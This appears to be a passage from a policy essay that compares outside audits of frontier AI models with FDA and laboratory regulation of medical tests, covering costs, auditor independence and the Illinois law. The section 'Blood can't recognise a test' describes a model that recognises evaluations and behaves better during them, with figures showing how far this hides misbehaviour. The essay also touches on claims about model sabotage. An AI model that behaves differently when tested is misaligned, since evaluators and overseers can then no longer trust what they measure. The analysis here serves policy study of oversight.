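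They also worry that evaluators who work inside companies will come to see the developer's questions as the natural ones to ask. The best reply is that some faults, such as the gaps METR found in Anthropic's monitoring, are visible only from inside. Using several evaluators, as the AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks, would reduce the risk while keeping that access.

Even a fully independent evaluator can follow a useless checklist. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own measures and change the scope as problems emerge. This makes audits harder to compare and makes it easier for a company to argue that the auditor treated it unfairly. Kalkar and colleagues offer a sensible compromise in which the evaluator would write down the main tests in advance and report any findings from further exploration separately. They would also allow a verdict of "insufficient evidence",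 so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

Even a thorough audit can quickly go out of date. Leading developers release a model about every two months on average, so an annual audit would happen once every six releases. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, adding checks after major releases and serious incidents, and monitoring fast-changing parts automatically.

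The delay until 2028 gives evaluators roughly a year and a half from the passage of the Illinois bill to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Companies will have to hire auditors then even if there are too few good ones.

### Catastrophes or everyday harm?

Kalkar and colleagues' broadest criticism is that these schemes concentrate on frontier developers and catastrophic risk. They think this focus lets developers set the agenda, and they cite a bill that Anthropic drafted and offered to Congress in October. Under the bill, the government would act only when an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A system that wrongly rejected thousands of job applicants would fall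 far below that threshold.

Employers, schools and hospitals often can't find out whether a system works in their own setting because the developer holds the necessary information. Kalkar and colleagues describe an audit of an algorithm at Michigan's unemployment agency. The agency relied on outside developers for its data and failed to give the state auditor complete and timely records. Kalkar and colleagues would require developers to share such information with the IVO that evaluates the finished system, much as the EU's AI Act requires developers to inform companies that build on their models.

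There are good reasons to start with the most severe risks. Brundage and colleagues argue that the lack of outside scrutiny matters most for frontier systems, because the risks are growing rapidly and many experts expect these systems to exceed human performance at most tasks within years. Some severe harms, such as an epidemic, can't be undone, whereas people can appeal a wrong decision about unemployment benefits. Checking one frontier model may also help protect the users of thousands of products built on it, which is useful when evaluators are scarce. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey for Virginia's study of IVOs that partly supports this priority. Respondents found IVOs useful mainly where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse", or where existing oversight was too weak.

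The criticism also fits Illinois and the two federal proposals well, but other schemes less so. Connecticut's pilot covers AI systems more generally and uses risk standards set by the state, and Brundage and colleagues' proposed audits would include ordinary errors, addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. Kalkar and colleagues have an interest in the matter, since two of them organise a project that tests AI in real-world use, which they want IVOs to do more of. Their argument is strongest for uses such as hiring and public benefits, where checking the underlying model can't show how the finished system treats people.

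## Where does the comparison with medical tests fail?

The comparison works badly for claims about what a model would never do, because no evaluator has a sample with a known answer, and the model may behave differently during the test. It works best for narrow claims with checkable answers, such as a score on a mathematics test. The main objections to mandatory review are that it costs too much, delays useful products and drives out small firms. These objections are stronger for laboratories than for the largest AI developers.

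### One use or thousands

A medical test has a stated purpose, and American device law depends heavily on that purpose. The FDA puts most laboratory instruments in its lowest-risk class if they aren't meant for a particular test. When a company includes the same instrument in a high-risk test, the agency reviews how well the instrument works in that test.

A general-purpose AI model resembles the instrument more than the test. By the same logic, regulators would mostly leave the model alone and examine the products that companies build on it, such as a program that ranks job applicants. This makes sense for ordinary errors, because a model's error rate depends on the task, but it makes less sense for dangerous abilities. A model that can plan a serious cyberattack can do so whatever purpose its developer states, so somebody has to test the model itself.

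Many claims about AI models have no reference answer. A proficiency testing programme can send laboratories a cholesterol sample and compare their results with a target value, and an AI evaluator can similarly check a model's answers to mathematics or coding problems. But no set of questions with known answers can settle whether a model is very unlikely to sabotage its developer. An evaluator has to judge whether the company's evidence supports that claim, which is closer to reviewing a laboratory's validation file than to scoring its test results. A numerical pass mark would make this judgement look more precise than it is.

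### Blood can't recognise a test

A model may recognise a test and behave better during it. A laboratory's staff can also take special care with a proficiency sample, but their care doesn't change the cholesterol level in the blood.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Its rate of misbehaviour in testing is then 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who runs 3,000 tests has about a 74% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, compared with 5% if the model never recognised a test. Running 30,000 tests would probably turn up a few cases, but the evaluator would still underestimate the true rate by a factor of ten.

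The laboratory rule against special treatment solves only part of the problem for AI. A company can order its staff to treat test questions like any others, but it can't be sure that the model will respond to them as it would to ordinary questions. Evaluators also need evidence from real use or from the model's internal workings.

### Many laboratories, few developers

FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*, the economic analysis published with the 2024 rule, counts 11,808 American laboratories that are allowed to perform the most complex kinds of testing. Using figures from New York, it estimates that about 10% of them offer tests they developed themselves. By contrast, METR's review of the risk of rogue AI agents covered four companies.

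Four companies are too few to set a correct answer by majority, or to show what a normal rate of error looks like.

Frontier AI is easier to inspect in one respect, because there are far fewer models than medical tests. The FDA expected laboratories to introduce or substantially change about 10,000 tests a year. Four developers that each released a model every two months would produce 24 models a year. Each model takes far more work to evaluate than a blood test, but outsiders could realistically examine every one.

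### Approvals that go out of date

The FDA expected that over 20 years, about half of laboratories' existing tests would change enough to need premarket review. AI companies often replace their best models within months, so by the time a regulator had approved one version, many customers might have moved on to the next.

Device regulation partly addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes in advance how it will make and check certain changes. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. A laboratory could use such a plan to add newly understood gene variants to a test's database. An AI developer could similarly agree with an evaluator on how to check routine updates. The method would not suit a much more capable model, because nobody can list beforehand everything it will be able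 to do.

An exemption for existing AI models would matter less than the FDA's exemption for existing tests, because newer models soon replace older ones. The exception is open-weight models, which people can download and keep using indefinitely.

### Results that are dangerous to publish

A laboratory can publish how often its test misses a cancer without helping anyone cause cancer. But when an AI evaluator has to keep a dangerous finding secret, outside scientists can't freely repeat the work.

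A medical company can protect trade secrets by putting confidential data in a "device master file" at the FDA. Another company's application can then rely on the data, which the FDA reads but the other company never sees. An AI developer could give safety data to a government institute in the same way, and a business building a medical chatbot on the model could refer to that file. This would work fairly well for commercial secrets. It would be a poorer substitute for publishing dangerous findings, because one institute is more likely to miss a mistake than many independent experts.

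### The case against reviewing laboratories' tests

Zinberg's *Unwise and Unauthorized* (2023) makes the fullest case against FDA review. Zinberg, a surgeon and lawyer at the Paragon Health Institute, a health policy think tank, argues that laboratories need to create and improve tests quickly. He quotes a 2015 paper that Paul Clement and Laurence Tribe wrote for the American Clinical Laboratory Association. They warned that waiting for test kits and FDA clearance during an outbreak could mean "potentially catastrophic delays".

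Zinberg thinks this is what happened in February 2020. Several academic laboratories had their own coronavirus tests, but the FDA told them to stop until they had emergency authorisation. The only test it had authorised, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, proved unreliable. The FDA changed its policy on February 29, after the virus had spread for weeks with very little testing.

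This is the best evidence against compulsory review. The FDA replies that emergency authorisation falls under a different law from ordinary review, and that it received far more applications than expected. It also found serious problems in most of the laboratory applications it examined first. The episode still shows that requiring review can do great harm when the reviewer has approved only one product and that product is faulty.

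The Association for Molecular Pathology says that in everyday care, the current system lets laboratories "rapidly incorporate new findings into practice" and modify their tests as medical knowledge advances. It wants to add a clinical validity requirement to CLIA without involving the FDA.

The cost of review is a particular worry for rare tests. Critics told the FDA that no authorised tests existed for sexually transmitted infections in children, although doctors need them when they suspect abuse. Manufacturers have little reason to pay for studies in such a small market, and a laboratory might drop its own test if it had to pay for a review. In a survey by the American Society for Microbiology, more than 80% of responding laboratories said they would consider discontinuing tests if the FDA's proposal took effect.

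The FDA answered that only 88 of the society's 36,000 members had responded. The sample was small, and the respondents had an interest in opposing the rule. But many of the society's members presumably don't run laboratories, so comparing 88 with 36,000 makes the survey look weaker than it was. The exception for unmet needs was a better answer, though it covered only laboratories serving patients within their own healthcare system. An independent laboratory with a new test for a rare disease could still have needed a review.

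The two sides also disagree about innovation. The FDA argued that manufacturers hesitate to develop new kits because laboratories can copy them without going through review. But it conceded in its economic analysis that the high cost of premarket approval "makes innovation less likely to come from smaller labs".

### What the FDA thought its rule was worth

The FDA estimated the rule's yearly benefits and costs over 20 years, in 2022 dollars and with future amounts discounted at 7% a year:

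| | Low estimate | Main estimate | High estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benefits per year | $0.99 billion | $3.51 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Costs per year | $0.57 billion | $1.29 billion | $3.56 billion |

In the main estimate, the benefits are about 2.7 times the costs. Most of the benefits come from avoiding harm to patients. The FDA had no count of the preventable harms caused by faulty tests, so it estimated about 53,000 a year by multiplying several uncertain figures, including the share of patients who receive a laboratory's own test. It put this share at 10%, which it described as a professional judgement. In one hospital system in Utah, laboratory-developed tests were 45% of the different tests on offer but only 3.9% of those that doctors ordered.

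The estimated benefits are proportional to this share, so using 3.9% would reduce them to about $1.37 billion a year, barely more than the costs. The FDA also assumed that 38% of the tests were "problematic". Using both 3.9% and the FDA's low figure of 22% for problematic tests would reduce the benefits to about $0.79 billion, well below the costs.

The proposed version of the rule had a weaker basis. It put the share of problematic tests at 47%, which was the share of laboratories that made many errors in the SPOT/Dx pilot. Zinberg objected that even these laboratories had identified most mutations correctly. The FDA agreed that it needed broader evidence and used New York's reviews and the COVID-19 applications instead.

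Zinberg's cost figures also come from the proposed rule, which would have cost small laboratories an estimated 22.9% of their receipts. The exceptions in the final rule cut the estimated cost to industry by 78%. In its final analysis, the FDA estimated an average cost of 5.8% of receipts across all affected laboratories, with a range of 2.5% to 16%. It still thought some small laboratories might close or never open.

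*Ten Words We Won't Miss* (Gonzalez, 2025) reports that the laboratory associations told the court the FDA had understated the costs by several orders of magnitude. Even a hundredfold error would put the costs at $129 billion a year, while the FDA estimated the affected laboratories' total receipts at about $15 billion. The claim therefore can't be right about the cost of compliance. More plausibly, the FDA missed something important by not putting a price on the tests that regulation would have kept laboratories from developing.

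The FDA acknowledged this gap in September 2025, when it removed the rule from its regulations. It estimated that without the rule the country would lose $3.72 billion in benefits each year and save $1.44 billion in costs, in 2024 dollars. But it noted that the ranges for benefits and costs overlapped, so ending the rule might be a net gain, and that the estimates excluded effects on innovation. Gonzalez found the admission "gratifying". The Center for Science in the Public Interest (2024), a consumer group, had defended the rule as the best balance of benefits and costs among the options the FDA considered.

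The cost breakdown may be the most useful figure for AI. The FDA attributed about 90% of the average cost per test to premarket review, which would have affected about 3% of tests. The earlier stages, which covered problem reports, registration, labelling and quality systems, accounted for the other 10% and would have affected up to 59% of tests. If AI costs follow a similar pattern, requiring developers to register models and report problems would cost far less than approving each model before release.

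### The case against compulsory AI audits

California nearly required outside audits of frontier models before Illinois did. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models hire an independent auditor every year. His veto message, which did not single out the audits, warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill might hold back innovation, though he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

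An audit with immature methods could create the same false confidence. Even Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, think their two highest levels of assurance are not yet feasible. They propose stating how much each audit had to take on trust. That helps if readers notice the difference between "the auditor found no problem" and "the model is safe". An audit of whether a company followed its own plan, like the one Illinois will require, needs less new science but also provides less information about the model.

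Critics can also point to the shortage of evaluators. The FDA faced a similar objection after the pandemic. Zinberg notes that by September 2021 the agency had authorised 412 COVID-19 tests but had not yet reviewed requests for another 370. It planned to have outside organisations review half of the laboratory tests that needed premarket notification, the route for many moderate-risk products. AI has fewer products to review but also fewer qualified reviewers, so a law that took effect immediately might lead to hurried audits. Illinois's delay until 2028 is reasonable if companies and governments pay to train evaluators in the meantime.

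In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that restricting who may build powerful AI, for example through licences, would concentrate the market in a few companies. An audit is much less restrictive than a licence, but it can still favour large firms. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion.

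Illinois addresses this concern by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less, but the exemption again raises Newsom's worry about dangerous models from small developers. No revenue threshold can fully resolve both objections. A threshold based on what a model can do would better reflect the danger, but someone would first have to test the small developers' models.

The laboratories' argument about losing access is weaker for AI. A patient with a rare disease may have no alternative if a laboratory drops its test, while most AI customers can keep using the previous model for a few weeks while outsiders check the next one. Delay is still harmful when the new model could help defenders fix security flaws or speed up medical research. The potential benefits of review are also much harder to estimate for AI. The FDA could at least start from data on misdiagnosis, but there are no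 comparable data on a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Which laboratory practices carry over

| Practice | Does it work for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| An outsider holds the answers and scores the work | Yes, for mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers |
| Staff treat test samples like ordinary work | Partly, for everyday performance; tests for dangerous abilities need extra effort |
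| Agreement among participants sets the correct answer | No, there are too few developers and their models may share mistakes |
| Cheating brings a harsher penalty than failing | Yes, because it gives companies a reason to report bad results honestly |
| A regulator approves a product for a stated use | Yes, for some products built on a model, but not for the model's dangerous abilities |
| Existing products are exempt from new rules | Mostly, because new models soon replace old ones, but open-weight models stay in use |
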